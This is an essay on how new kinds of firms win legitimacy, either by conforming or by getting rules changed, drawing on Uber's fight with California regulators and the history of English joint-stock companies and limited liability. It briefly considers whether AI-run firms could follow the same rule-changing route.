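# How new kinds of firms win acceptance by changing the rules, and whether AI-run firms could

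## Two ways a new kind of firm becomes accepted

A new kind of firm cannot last long unless officials let it trade and customers, lenders and workers are willing to deal with it. Most new firms win this acceptance by the conformity route, adopting the structures and practices that existing rules and expectations require. A few take the rule-changing route, getting legislators, regulators or the public to change the laws or expectations to fit the firm. Companies run by artificial intelligence began to face this choice in 2026, with bills in Delaware and Argentina.

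American car sales show both routes in a single industry. Many states forbid manufacturers to sell cars directly to the public, so they must use independent dealers. The large carmakers tried several times to pare these laws back, but the laws stood for more than fifty years and the carmakers kept selling through dealers. When Tesla started in 2003, its founders concluded that dealers would have little reason to promote electric cars, which take longer to sell and need less of the servicing that dealerships provide. They decided from the beginning to sell direct, knowing that many states prohibited it, and the company then fought the prohibition state by state. By early 2016 car dealers had blocked Tesla in several states, but it was slowly winning most of its fights, according to *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a draft article by two law professors (Barry and Pollman, 2016). Ford had made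 less progress against these laws, although it was then worth more than twice as much as Tesla on the stock market.

Either route gives a firm legitimacy. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, defined this as a general perception that an organization's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. He distinguished three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the people judging, as when passengers approve of a taxi service because it gets them home. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organization does right. An organization has cognitive legitimacy when it makes sense to people, or when it is so familiar that nobody thinks to question it. People can be familiar with an organization without understanding it. For example, few depositors could explain how a bank creates money, but hardly any find banks strange.

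### Why organizations come to look alike

Sociologists of the 1970s and 1980s mostly studied conformity. They wanted to explain why organizations with very different work kept adopting the same departments, procedures and job titles, often without evidence that these helped. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt such structures because the surrounding society regards them as rational and proper. Once psychologists had developed a theory of personnel selection and begun to certify specialists in it, personnel departments appeared in organizations of every sort. Having one made an organization look responsible and helped protect it from charges of negligence, whether or not the department picked better staff. On this account, conforming gives an organization legitimacy and a better chance of survival, even if it doesn't make the organization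 more efficient.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, named three pressures that make organizations alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organizations a firm depends on, such as a large customer. Mimetic pressure arises when managers are unsure what to do and copy a firm that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because accountants or lawyers with the same training bring the same ideas of good practice to every firm that hires them. Organizations grow more alike even though each manager may be acting sensibly to improve his or her own.

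Conforming gives a firm the recognized forms of accountability but doesn't guarantee that it is accountable in practice. Meyer and Rowan observed that the structures that win approval often get in the way of the work, so organizations let their staff depart from the formal structure, and outsiders extend good faith where they might have inspected. A firm can therefore have a board, an auditor and a compliance office and still be hard for outsiders to scrutinize.

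The theory also left little room for firms that refuse to conform. In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver tried to account for them by setting out a range of responses to outside pressure, from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to manipulation, in which an organization tries to influence the rules themselves. Founders in a new industry have a particular reason to consider manipulation, because they have no template to copy. *Fools Rush in?* (Aldrich and Fiol, 2007; first published in 1994) describes such founders as short of legitimacy in two senses. People do not yet take the new form of business for granted, and it may not fit accepted principles and rules. Founders then have to build the context for their firm as well as the firm. Aldrich and Fiol admitted that this was speculative, since almost nobody had studied the industries that tried to form and failed.

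### Regulatory entrepreneurship

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017), the published version of the 2016 draft, names the most deliberate form of rule-changing. A firm engages in regulatory entrepreneurship when it takes up a line of business and makes legal change "a significant part of the business plan". The draft applies the term to a line of business rather than a whole company. Google was a regulatory entrepreneur in self-driving cars, which could not make money unless states opened their roads to them, but not in search, which was plainly legal. The draft also treats regulatory entrepreneurship as a matter of degree, with no fixed threshold for how important legal change must be. The change can be informal, since a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a statute gives the firm what a repeal would.

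Ordinary corporate lobbying is older and mostly defensive. American carmakers lobbied for decades against stricter fuel-efficiency rules, but nobody founded those companies with a plan to repeal laws against making cars. Banks are a closer case. The law once confined them to particular regions, and profitable banks challenged those limits for years until the limits weakened. Barry and Pollman still leave them outside the definition, because the banks already had a legal business and wanted to expand it.

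Regulatory entrepreneurship also differs from regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm takes the law as given and changes the form of a transaction, but not its economic substance, so that a more favourable rule applies. A regulatory entrepreneur tries to change the rule itself. Omari Simmons, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought the distinction useful but warned that it may blur in practice. A firm that starts by exploiting a gap in the law may later lobby to keep it open. In a 2019 post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, Pollman suggested that arbitrage may give way to regulatory entrepreneurship when the law is unfavourable to a business model almost everywhere. Arbitrage needs a jurisdiction with a convenient gap, so without one, a firm that wants to operate globally may do better to try to change the law.

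Pollman and Barry document three tactics. First, a company starts trading under a generous reading of unclear law, or in plain breach of the law, and asks forgiveness later, as the ride-hailing firm Uber did in many cities. Second, it grows as fast as it can, at a loss if necessary, so that by the time regulators act, a ban would anger a great many people. Third, it organizes its customers and suppliers to write to officials, sign petitions and vote. Starting early gives the company time to grow, and growth gives it more people to organize. These companies also hire lobbyists and put political operatives on their boards, as established firms do. But while conventional lobbyists prefer quiet access to officials, these companies have often done best by making the dispute as public as possible.

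### The conditions that favour it

Barry and Pollman argue that only some businesses can do this, depending on their product and their users. A software company can add a user at almost no cost, while an advertising agency has to tailor its service to each client and so cannot gain many users before regulators step in. The company also needs to be in frequent contact with its users and know something about them, particularly where they live, because legislators pay more attention to their own constituents. Barry and Pollman cite research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that American policy is hard to change and changes most readily when high earners want it to. Affluent users therefore help, but so do users of modest means with a sympathetic story. Platforms, which connect buyers with sellers, often attract both groups. Tesla found this harder, since its cheapest car cost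 $70,000 until shortly before the draft appeared.

The law in question matters at least as much. If the penalty is a fine on the company, the company may pay it and carry on. The risk of prison for executives is a stronger deterrent. In some states running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and mobile-payment firms have been careful as a result. State and local laws are easier to change than national ones, partly because the political fights cost less. Two months before New York City's 2013 mayoral election, the candidates had spent about $30 million in total, while spending on all the 2012 federal elections was roughly $7 billion. Unlike a firm fighting a single national law, a firm facing fifty states or several hundred cities can also choose where to start, drop a losing fight and come back after an election.

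Courts are a poor setting for the strategy because large numbers of users have little influence on a judge who holds office for life. The file-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo both had to fight national copyright law in federal court and went bankrupt. But the makers of video recorders won their copyright case in the Supreme Court. Federal Express also succeeded, getting Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977 after it began lobbying in 1976. However, its largest competitor had changed sides and the head of its regulator was an ally, neither of which the company could have arranged. Barry and Pollman treat Federal Express as a borderline case because it tried to live with the law before trying to change it.

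Most of the companies in the article are start-ups, because start-ups have less to lose from a legal upheaval. They have no settled, profitable business to protect, and their investors expect years of losses and a high chance of failure. An established company also risks its reputation for keeping the law.

This list is drawn from cases that the two lawyers chose, many of them famous successes, and not from a count of all the firms that tried. It therefore shows how the strategy can work but not how often it does. Money alone does not guarantee success. A group called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a ballot measure that would have legalized marijuana and let only the measure's backers grow it, and the measure lost. Officials may also have learned from experience since then. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Pollman said in The Regulatory Review's interview *On Startups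 and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that regulators were becoming more alert to start-ups that push at legal limits, though they still struggled to keep up and to decide when to respond.

### Permission is not acceptance

A firm that wins such a fight gains legal permission, in the form of a statute, a licence or a promise of non-enforcement. Acceptance is a belief held by many people who never vote on the statute, and a firm can have permission or acceptance without the other. Napster had a large and growing user base, which publicity from the lawsuit enlarged further, but it had no lawful business. Google's car project was closer to the opposite case. By early 2016, California, Florida, Michigan, Nevada and Washington, D.C., had passed laws allowing tests on public roads, but people still feared that driverless cars would destroy thousands of jobs.

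Pollman allowed for something like this gap when The Regulatory Review asked her how to judge whether mobilizing users works. Success could mean that the company got the law it wanted, or that years later there is more competition and customers and others are better off. A company may get its law without bringing about those later benefits.

### Firms that AI systems run

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, such as setting prices, choosing suppliers, hiring contractors and answering complaints, whether or not humans own it. People usually assume that such a firm would have to take the conformity route to acceptance by becoming human-legible. This means that people outside the firm could see who decides, understand why, and hold someone to account. The history of regulatory entrepreneurship suggests another route, in which a firm changes the rules.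 It is unclear whether an AI-run firm that could do this would still face pressure to stay understandable to humans.

Where a statute requires a company to have a human director, a legislature can remove that coercive pressure by amending the statute. But the law is only one of the forces that hold organizations to the expected forms. Meyer and Rowan also list public opinion, the views of important constituents, what people learn in school and university, social prestige, and the standards of prudence that courts apply when something goes wrong. A bill for AI-run companies would leave most of these unchanged. A bank could still refuse to lend to a company whose decisions nobody could explain, and a judge could still find that the company had acted as no prudent business would.

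Not all of these other pressures push towards understanding. Two of Suchman's grounds for legitimacy, self-interest and familiarity, do not require it. The riders who signed Uber's petitions wanted rides, and they did not need to know how the algorithm that set their fares worked. An AI-run firm with a cheap and useful service might find similar support among people who had no idea how it reached its decisions, and after enough years they might stop wondering.

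## Starting business before the law has a category for it

People can only get used to a service that is already running, so a firm that hopes to change the rules has a reason to open before it has permission. The risk it takes depends on the state of the law when it opens.

Sometimes the law does not cover a business because the people who wrote it never imagined that business. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of fire safety in rented rooms. An inspection system designed for a 500-room hotel with full-time staff does not work for a homeowner who rents out a spare bedroom ten days a year and is at work when the inspector comes, even though everyone may agree that guests need a way out of a burning building.

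More often, the law has categories and people dispute which one the business belongs in. A car ordered by phone might be a taxi, a limousine, or a private car whose driver is giving somebody a lift, and each has its own rules.

In other places the law plainly forbids the business, but officials either don't enforce it or impose fines that a company can afford. Miami-Dade County, for instance, required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber started there anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers, and paid the fines and impound fees, according to law professor Michael Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024).

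Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a firm is genuinely disputing what the law means or plainly breaking it, since a firm that is breaking the law has an interest in calling it unclear. Barry and Pollman observe that a motivated entrepreneur can often manufacture a grey area by arguing that officials cannot have meant to prohibit something that did not exist when they wrote the rule.

### From UberCab to the transportation network company

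In October 2010 San Francisco's transit agency and the state's transport regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), ordered a local start-up called UberCab, later Uber, to stop trading. Its app let people summon and pay for a limousine, at a price between a taxi's and an ordinary car service's. The complaint seems to have been that the app turned limousines into unlicensed cabs, as Techdirt's *Company Making Cab/Limo Rides More Efficient Ordered To Stop* (2010) explained. Californian cities regulated taxis, which could pick people up in the street. The state regulated limousines as "charter-party carriers", and passengers had to book them in advance. Uber reportedly ignored the order.

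At this stage Uber used only registered limousine drivers. Two rivals, Lyft and SideCar, paid unregistered drivers to carry passengers in their own cars. Uber first lobbied local governments to prosecute them, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Later in 2012, by Kang's account, Uber launched UberX, which did much the same thing, and Kalanick began to argue that the law did not cover such rides.

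In November, CPUC (2012) announced citations of $20,000 each against Lyft, SideCar and Uber for operating illegally. Five weeks later the state commission opened a rulemaking, a formal proceeding to decide what rules should apply to such companies. In 2013 its enforcement staff reached settlements that let all three operate until the proceeding ended. Auto Rental News' *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order* (2013) reported that the taxi administrator in Los Angeles ordered the three to stop in late June, even though the state had authorized them to operate.

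The companies gave different arguments for why the old rules did not apply to them. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) sets out these arguments and rejects them one at a time.

Uber argued that it was a technology company supplying an app, and that state law barred the commission from regulating internet-based services. It compared itself to Google, which had not become an electricity utility by making PowerMeter, a tool that showed households how much power they used. The commission answered that Google took no money from PowerMeter's users, while Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed the rest to the driver. It thought Uber did essentially the same job as a limousine company's dispatch office, and that using a phone to arrange a ride did not change the nature of the ride.

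Lyft argued that its passengers made voluntary donations, so nobody was carrying them for compensation. The commission had dealt with a similar claim in 1965, when the owner of a skating arena wanted to drive customers there, perhaps for free. It decided then that a business carries people for compensation if it gets any business benefit from the trip, and it applied the same test to Lyft.

Lyft and SideCar also relied on an exemption for ridesharing, which covered people travelling between home and work, or sharing a work-related trip, where the lift was incidental to the driver's own journey. The companies' recruiting material made this claim hard to sustain. Lyft told prospective drivers that they could make up to $35 an hour, and SideCar told them to "Drive where you want, when you want".

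But the companies won on the issue that had caused the trouble in 2010, which was whether their rides were "prearranged". California's statute did not define the term. Washington State required at least 15 minutes' notice for such a ride, and an international association of transport regulators had proposed 30. The commission declined to set any minimum. It decided that a ride was prearranged if the passenger had downloaded the app, accepted its terms and entered a location before the car came, even if the car came only three minutes later.

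The commission then created a category that none of the three companies had quite asked for, the transportation network company, or TNC. Uber wanted the commission to find that it had no jurisdiction, SideCar wanted a safe harbour within the ridesharing exemption, and Lyft wanted donations not to count as pay, though it accepted the need for some overarching rules. The taxi and limousine firms wanted the existing rules to apply to everyone. The commission's president, Michael Peevey, was the lead commissioner on the case, according to Auto Rental News. To create the category, the commission relied on a broad statutory power that it had used in 1997 to write special rules for carriers of infants and children.

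A transportation network company (TNC) is an organization of any legal form that uses an app or online platform to connect paying passengers with drivers who use their personal vehicles. The company needs a state permit, but its drivers do not. It is not allowed to own the cars, and its drivers are not allowed to pick up people who hail them in the street. To get the permit, the company had to accept duties such as insurance and driver checks. The new rules did not limit the number of cars, whereas many cities limited the number of taxis through medallion systems.

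The decision established that the state could regulate these businesses and that private drivers could lawfully carry passengers for them. It left Uber's original limousine service for a later phase because those drivers did not use personal cars. Uber had welcomed the draft in July, when its *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) told customers that Uber's core business could continue unchanged, but three weeks later its lawyers were still disputing the commission's jurisdiction. Insurance Journal (2013) noted that the companies hoped the ruling would help clarify their legal status elsewhere. San Francisco's transit agency objected in SFMTA's *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (2013) that the commission was leaving the enforcement of critical safety rules to the companies it was supposed to regulate.

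### Entry as a calculation

Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows why a firm might start in such conditions even if it expects to lose.

Suppose acceptance would be worth $500 million to the firm, the firm has a 30% chance of getting it, and its spending and expected fines total $100 million. The average gain is 30% of $500 million, or $150 million, so entry is worth $50 million on average, although the firm will lose its $100 million seven times in ten. If the chance of acceptance is 15%, the average gain falls to $75 million and entry loses $25 million on average. The firm breaks even at a 20% chance.

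Slow enforcement raises the firm's expected profit in two ways. It gives the firm time to win customers who would object to a ban, which raises its chance of acceptance, and in this example each extra percentage point is worth $5 million. It also lets the firm find out how the fight is going before it has spent all the money. Suppose the firm with a 15% chance can spend $40 million first, and that half the time it then learns its case is hopeless and gives up. Its average spending falls from $100 million to $70 million, while its average gain before costs stays at $75 million, so on average it makes $5 million instead of losing $25 million.

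Fines on drivers could stop the business too, because a part-time driver who faces a fine larger than a month's earnings will probably stop driving. Uber therefore paid the fines itself. In Paris, it kept running its UberPop service after a new transport law made it illegal, and the head of Uber France promised to support any driver who was fined. Paying the fines moves the loss from drivers to investors, who can bear it more easily. A venture fund that backed ten firms on the 30% terms above would expect about seven to fail but still expect an overall profit of $500 million.

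Investors can't serve an executive's prison sentence, however. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, advised start-ups that breaking a fairly minor law was often tactically wise. He reasoned that the company might be sued out of existence, but its officers would risk little personally beyond the time they had put in. Criminal liability puts those officers at greater personal risk. An executive might accept a 70% chance of the company failing but refuse a 5% chance of going to jail. French prosecutors tried this approach, and by September 2015 Uber executives were awaiting trial in Paris. The approach requires a human officer to charge. An AI-run firm without one would face only financial risk, unless the law held its owners or developers responsible.

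### Where the tactic breaks

The European Union's highest court rejected Uber's claim to be a technology company. Elite Taxi, an association of Barcelona taxi drivers, had sued over UberPop, which used unlicensed drivers in their own cars, as UberX did. The Spanish court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what kind of service Uber provided. The answer mattered because EU law limits the rules that member states can impose on online services but leaves them much freer to regulate local transport. In December 2017 the Court ruled that Uber was providing a service in the field of transport. It reasoned that these drivers would not have been carrying passengers without the app, and that Uber had decisive influence over how they worked because it set the maximum fare, collected the money and exercised some control over the cars and the drivers' conduct.

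California's regulator had reached a similar decision four years earlier, but the consequences differed because the two bodies had different powers. The commission could reject Uber's description of itself and then write new rules that let the business continue. The Court could only decide which existing category applied, and its answer left each member state free to enforce its own taxi law.

The case also shows the danger that private lawsuits pose to firms that start without permission. Kang argues that this strategy works only where the government decides whether to enforce the law, because elected officials care what voters think and a competitor with a right to sue does not. American taxi companies sued where they could, but courts largely dismissed their claims.

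Uber also lost in national politics. It opened in Denmark in 2014, and by early 2017 Danish politicians were preparing a new taxi law. The law's requirements included fare meters and seat sensors, which did not suit a service that relied on private cars and a phone. Uber closed its Danish service that April. It had provoked a change in the law, as regulatory entrepreneurs hope to, but not the change it wanted.

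Uber introduced UberPop in the Netherlands in 2014, although Dutch law required anyone driving passengers for pay to have a licence. It then tried to get the law changed and failed, as Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019) describe in *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*. Uber withdrew UberPop in 2015 but kept its service with licensed drivers, so it did not lose the whole Dutch market. A firm that can fall back on a lawful version of its product has less at stake when it breaks the rules, and the $100 million in the calculation above would overstate its loss.

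### Whether such lawbreaking informs lawmaking

Kang defends firms that start this way, within limits. He draws on the property scholars Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal, who argued that some people who broke property law, such as squatters and civil rights protesters at sit-ins, exposed faults in it and led to its revision. Kang argues that Uber, by opening first, forced officials to decide whether the old taxi rules still made sense at a time when voters knew what they stood to lose. Those rules had protected existing firms for decades, and most voters never thought about them. If Uber had obeyed the San Francisco order in 2010, few people would have tried the service, and there would have been no public demand to set against the taxi trade's objections. Kang does not claim that Uber had the protesters' moral purpose, and he concedes that wealthy, well-connected companies are hardly underdogs.

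The dates in California give this some support. The commission opened its rulemaking within weeks of citing the companies and adopted rules for them nine months later. It could have created a category without anyone breaking the rules, but it is hard to say when it would have done so.

The public learned only part of what it needed to know, though. Uber often cut fares so far that rides cost passengers almost nothing, so people were judging the service at a price that could not last. They also could not easily see the risks. According to the 2013 decision, until it took effect, someone hurt in a crash on an Uber trip might find that no insurer would pay. That included pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, had not chosen to use the service. In some places Uber also tried to avoid detection by inspectors, which kept information from the officials who were supposed to be learning from the experiment.

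Kang answers some of this by arguing that the public can still say no. Residents of Austin, Texas, had already tried Uber and Lyft when the companies fought the city's rules in a public vote in 2016, lost by 56% to 44%, and left. Most residents had little trouble without them, and smaller companies willing to follow the rules replaced them. But the Texas legislature later overrode the rules that voters had kept, as Kang records in a footnote.

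The other objection is about fairness, and Uber's own history supports it. Before launching UberX, Uber used registered drivers and asked officials to stop competitors that did not. Lyft and SideCar carried on, and Uber copied them. When the authorities are slow to act against a firm that ignores the law, its law-abiding rivals must either ignore it too or lose customers. Taxi owners could not easily do the same, since they had already paid for their permits. The price of a New York taxi medallion fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016. Some of the earlier price reflected protection from competition that the public had no particular reason to keep providing, but the people who lost the money had bought medallions because the law required them.

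Biber and colleagues suggest a way to get the benefit of new businesses with less of this unfairness. A regulator can block a new kind of firm, exempt it, apply the old rules to it, or write new ones. Whichever it chooses, they say, it should start by presuming that the law does not favour one form of organization over another, and ask separately whether people who relied on the old rules deserve compensation. California went part of the way by promising to review its limousine rules in a second phase.

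Kang's defence is most persuasive where the law was uncertain, as with the meaning of "prearranged", which somebody had to test before a regulator would define it. The defence is much weaker for the Dutch case, where the licensing rule was clear and Uber could have argued for a change while using licensed drivers. Even in California, the new category did not end the disobedience. In January 2016 the commission held Uber's subsidiary Rasier-CA in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 decision that had made UberX lawful (CPUC, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt*, 2016).

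## How joint-stock companies became lawful

California created a legal category for Uber about three years after ordering it to stop. English joint-stock companies waited far longer. Parliament restricted them in 1720, and until 1844 investors in England needed permission from the Crown or Parliament to form a corporation. Many formed companies without it, using contracts and trusts to imitate a corporation.

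### What investors wanted

A joint-stock company pools money from many people in a common fund and gives them shares they can sell. The main alternative was a partnership. English law did not treat a partnership as separate from its partners. Each partner could therefore bind the others and was liable for the firm's debts, and any change of partners dissolved the firm. Partnerships suited a few merchants who knew each other, but not a venture that needed money from hundreds of strangers for decades.

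A corporation solved these problems because the law treated it as a person. Freeman, Pearson and Taylor (2013), in *Law, politics and the governance of English and Scottish joint-stock companies, 1600–1850*, list what businessmen hoped to gain from incorporation. A corporation outlived its members, so shares could change hands without anyone having to set the firm up again. It could own property, sue in its own name and make its own by-laws. Many promoters also wanted a monopoly.

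The separate fund protected the business from its members' debts. The corporation owned its ships, so a bankrupt shareholder's creditors could not seize them. At first, trading corporations raised money for a limited period and then paid it back. According to *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism* (Watson, 2025), the English East India Company got permanent capital with a new charter in 1657.

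Limited liability is missing from this list. Harris (2020), in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, argues that it did not exist as a distinct feature of companies until about 1800. Early corporations borrowed little, and there was no procedure for creditors to wind up an insolvent one, so the question of whether creditors could pursue shareholders rarely arose. The Bank of England raised £1.2 million from 1,520 shareholders in 1694, although neither its charter nor its act of Parliament limited their liability. Watson thinks that shareholders in corporations were already safe from outside creditors. She cites lawyers' advice to this effect in a Virginia Company debate of 1622, but concedes that no court had definitively settled the point.

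### Who wanted the Bubble Act

To incorporate in England, promoters needed a royal charter or, increasingly after the revolution of 1688, an act of Parliament. In the boom of 1719–20, many sold shares to the public without either. The Bubble Act of 1720 made it illegal to act as a corporation or issue transferable shares without such authority.

Established firms used the Bubble Act to shut out newcomers. Parliament passed it at the height of the boom, before the South Sea Company's shares collapsed, and not in a panic afterwards, as the legal historian F. W. Maitland described. Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence that the company was involved in the act's passage. The company was converting the national debt into its own shares and needed investors to keep buying, while smaller companies were competing for the same money. Harris therefore calls the act special-interest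 legislation. The act also provided for exclusive charters for two new marine insurance corporations, and Robin Pearson has examined the part their investors played in its passage.

The act probably stopped some ventures. Soon after it passed, Humphry Morice, who was planning a slave-trading company, asked five of London's best-known lawyers to look for loopholes. They suggested several ways to structure the company, but he soon let the project lapse, as *‘Mr Morice is said to appear at the head’* recounts. The Crown's law officers also became less willing to approve charters, and petitions became rare. Freeman and colleagues attribute part of this decline to tight money and a depression. They count only one prosecution under the act before 1800.

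### A company made from a trust

In the second half of the eighteenth century, lawyers developed a substitute, the unincorporated company. Its founding document was a deed of settlement, a contract among the investors and a few trustees they had chosen.

The trustees became the legal owners of the common fund and promised to use it only for the purposes in the deed. A court had ruled in 1673 that a trustee's own creditors could not claim property he held on trust, so the fund was fairly safe from the trustees' debts. The deed put directors in charge, took away the shareholders' power to bind one another, and let them sell their shares. A sale did not break up the business, because the trustees kept the property whoever held the shares. By the end of the century the deed commonly stated that each shareholder was liable only up to the value of his own share.

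Officials sometimes encouraged firms to operate without a charter. In 1783 the Phoenix Fire Office, an insurer with 89 shareholders, applied unsuccessfully for a charter. The Attorney General could have declared the business illegal under the Bubble Act, but instead he told the promoters that a "voluntary partnership" would be an easy way to proceed.

This looks more like regulatory arbitrage than regulatory entrepreneurship. The promoters accepted the ban and found a legal form that produced much the same result. Unlike Uber, they had little reason to seek a public fight.

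Freeman and colleagues studied the constitutions of 452 companies founded in England and Scotland between 1720 and 1844, which they estimate is up to a third of all those formed. Of the 365 English companies, 141 were unincorporated, or 39%. The proportion varied greatly by industry:

| English companies in the sample | Incorporated | Unincorporated |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | 50 | 0 |
| Railways | 41 | 0 |
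| Gas | 21 | 20 |
| Manufacturing and trade | 4 | 16 |
| Insurance | 1 | 43 |
| Banking | 0 | 39 |

Canal and railway promoters had to go to Parliament because they needed powers to take other people's land, which no private contract could give them. Insurers and banks did not need such powers, so the substitute spread mainly in industries like theirs, where a firm needed only its investors' money and its customers' consent.

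### What the deed could not do

The law still treated an unincorporated company as a partnership, so in principle every shareholder had to be a party to any lawsuit by or against it. However, trustees could sue on contracts made in their own names, and Parliament gave some companies the right to sue through an officer. Shareholders who wanted to sue their own directors had more trouble, because the Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, generally required every shareholder to take part.

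Outside creditors were a greater danger to investors. In *Waugh v Carver* (1793) a court held that people who shared a firm's profits were partners in it, even if they had not meant to be. Suppose a company failed with debts of £50,000 and £30,000 in its fund. Its creditors could pursue the shareholders for the missing £20,000, and a shareholder who had put in £100 might lose his house. The clause in the deed would not help him, because the creditors had never agreed to it.

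A company could get round this by putting the limit into its contracts with outsiders. Insurers wrote it into their policies, and early nineteenth-century courts upheld it. But the limit did not bind suppliers whose contracts left it out, or people the company had injured, who had no contract with it.

The companies' constitutions show that many promoters wanted more than the substitute could give. In the sample, no unincorporated company founded before 1800 provided for a later application to incorporate. Among the English ones, 16% of those founded between 1800 and 1825 did, as did 69% of those founded between 1826 and 1844.

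Scotland offers a comparison because Scots law already treated a partnership as separate from its members. The Bubble Act applied there too, but judges almost never cited it. By the 1840s Scotland had over 100 joint-stock companies with a total capital of about £19 million, and most had no corporate privileges. But they had to hold land through trustees and sometimes had trouble with debts owed from England. More than half of the unincorporated Scottish companies founded after 1825 provided for later incorporation. Freeman, Pearson and Taylor (2007), in *Different and better?*, therefore question whether Scots law gave these companies a significant advantage.

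### Repeal and registration

The courts began to enforce the Bubble Act again in 1808, which led more unincorporated companies to ask Parliament for private acts. Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825. The repealing act also let the Crown grant charters that left members partly or wholly liable for a company's debts. The Attorney General who drafted the repealing act expected this to make officials more willing to grant charters.

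After repeal, courts still treated unincorporated companies as partnerships, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, still thought it illegal to raise money by selling freely transferable shares. Queen Mary University of London's *Company Law Historical* dates the end of this uncertainty to 1843.

Joint-stock companies had meanwhile become a large part of the economy. Harris puts their number in the United Kingdom at 24 in 1740, 61 in 1811 and 216 in 1834. Their total nominal capital rose from £20 million in 1760 to £90 million in 1810 and £240 million in 1844. Nominal capital is the face value of the shares, and investors had often paid in much less. Some canal companies began by collecting only a tenth.

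The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let promoters in England incorporate by registering, without a charter or their own act of Parliament. Parliament passed it in response to fraud, after a select committee had catalogued the ways companies deceived investors. The act tried to prevent such frauds through minimum capital, public disclosure and two-stage registration. It did not limit shareholders' liability, and another act of the same year let creditors wind up an insolvent company and collect from its shareholders.

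While the act was in force (1844 to 1856), promoters abandoned 76% of companies before the second stage of registration. Watson blames the act's requirements and difficulties in enforcing it, although some of these companies would presumably have failed under any rules.

Shareholders, meanwhile, were losing the right to inspect their companies' books. Among English companies in the sample of constitutions, 53% of those founded before 1826 opened their account books to shareholders at all times, but only 32% of later ones did. The proportion that explicitly closed the books to shareholders rose from 4% to 29%. Most of the later companies gave shareholders summary accounts instead. In 1845 Parliament wrote a similar compromise into its standard constitution for companies incorporated by special act. Unless a company chose other rules, auditors would check the books and shareholders could inspect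 them only around the time of the general meeting.

### The fight over limited liability

Until 1855, a company in England needed special permission for limited liability, and its competitors could object. In 1852 the London, Liverpool and North American Screw Steam-ship Company applied to the Board of Trade for a charter. Samuel Cunard, whose shipping line had a government mail contract, protested that he would have no confidence in competing with a company that had limited liability. William Brown, a shipowner and MP for Liverpool, took up the case in the Commons. The applicants replied that Cunard was defending a monopoly backed by a public subsidy.

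Chaplin (2016), in *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England*, found that Brown himself had interests in overseas shipping companies with limited liability. She also shows how the dispute grew into a campaign to make limited liability available to everyone. In early 1853, Robert Lamont, a shipowner behind the new company, began working covertly towards this with Edwin Field, a solicitor, and Robert Lowe, an MP who wrote leading articles for *The Times*. Lamont resembles a modern regulatory entrepreneur more than the Phoenix's promoters do, because his company sought a change in its legal position to raise the money it needed.

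Many opponents of limited liability thought it dishonourable not to pay one's debts in full, and feared that investors who were not responsible for a company's debts would let its managers gamble. The banker Lord Overstone warned that under limited liability the commercial world would "teem with all monstrous things". Others thought limited liability unfair to businessmen who risked everything they owned and would now have to compete with people who did not.

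The reformers answered that unlimited liability already favoured the rich. People with modest savings could not safely buy shares, because one company's failure might ruin them. In August 1852 *The Times*, in an article that Chaplin thinks sounds like Lowe, claimed that "the rich dread the competition of the associated capital of the poor". Some reformers also hoped that giving workers a stake in business would turn them away from socialism.

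The reformers also denied that unlimited liability made business safe. John Bailey Brown argued in a pamphlet that it frightened respectable people away from bank shares, and he blamed it for the financial crisis of 1847. Jonathan Pim, a Dublin barrister, recalled that many firms that had seemed sound turned out to be weak in 1847. The reformers reasoned that creditors would know what they could rely on if a company had a defined capital.

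The Limited Liability Act of 1855 made limited liability generally available to companies with at least 25 members. Lowe's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1856 reduced the minimum to seven. The members had to register a memorandum of association, and the company had to put the word "Limited" in its name as a warning to creditors. But each member needed only one share, of any face value, and nobody had to pay in any money before registering. That weakened the argument that creditors could rely on a company's defined capital, since that capital could be almost nothing.

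The word "Limited" in a company's name gave fair warning to a bank, which could refuse to lend or ask for security. It did not help a person injured by the company's ship, who had not chosen to deal with the company. Limited liability moved part of the risk of such injuries from shareholders to the people who might be injured.

### A company with one real owner

The men who drafted the Companies Act of 1862, which consolidated these rules, still thought of a company as an association of people. Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, tested that idea by turning his own business into a limited company. The law required seven shareholders, so six members of his family held one share each and he held the rest. When the company failed, the holders of its debentures (loans secured on its assets) stood to take everything that was left. The liquidator claimed that the company was a sham and that Salomon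 should pay its other creditors himself. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the law report, *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, lists Salomon as a pauper.

Lord Halsbury thought the important question, and perhaps the only one, was whether the business "was a company at all". The Lords decided that it was. They reasoned that a court should apply the statute's requirements without adding to them, and the statute did not require the seven members to be independent of one another. The decision, reported in 1897, let one person own a business in substance without being liable for its debts, as long as the paperwork was in order.

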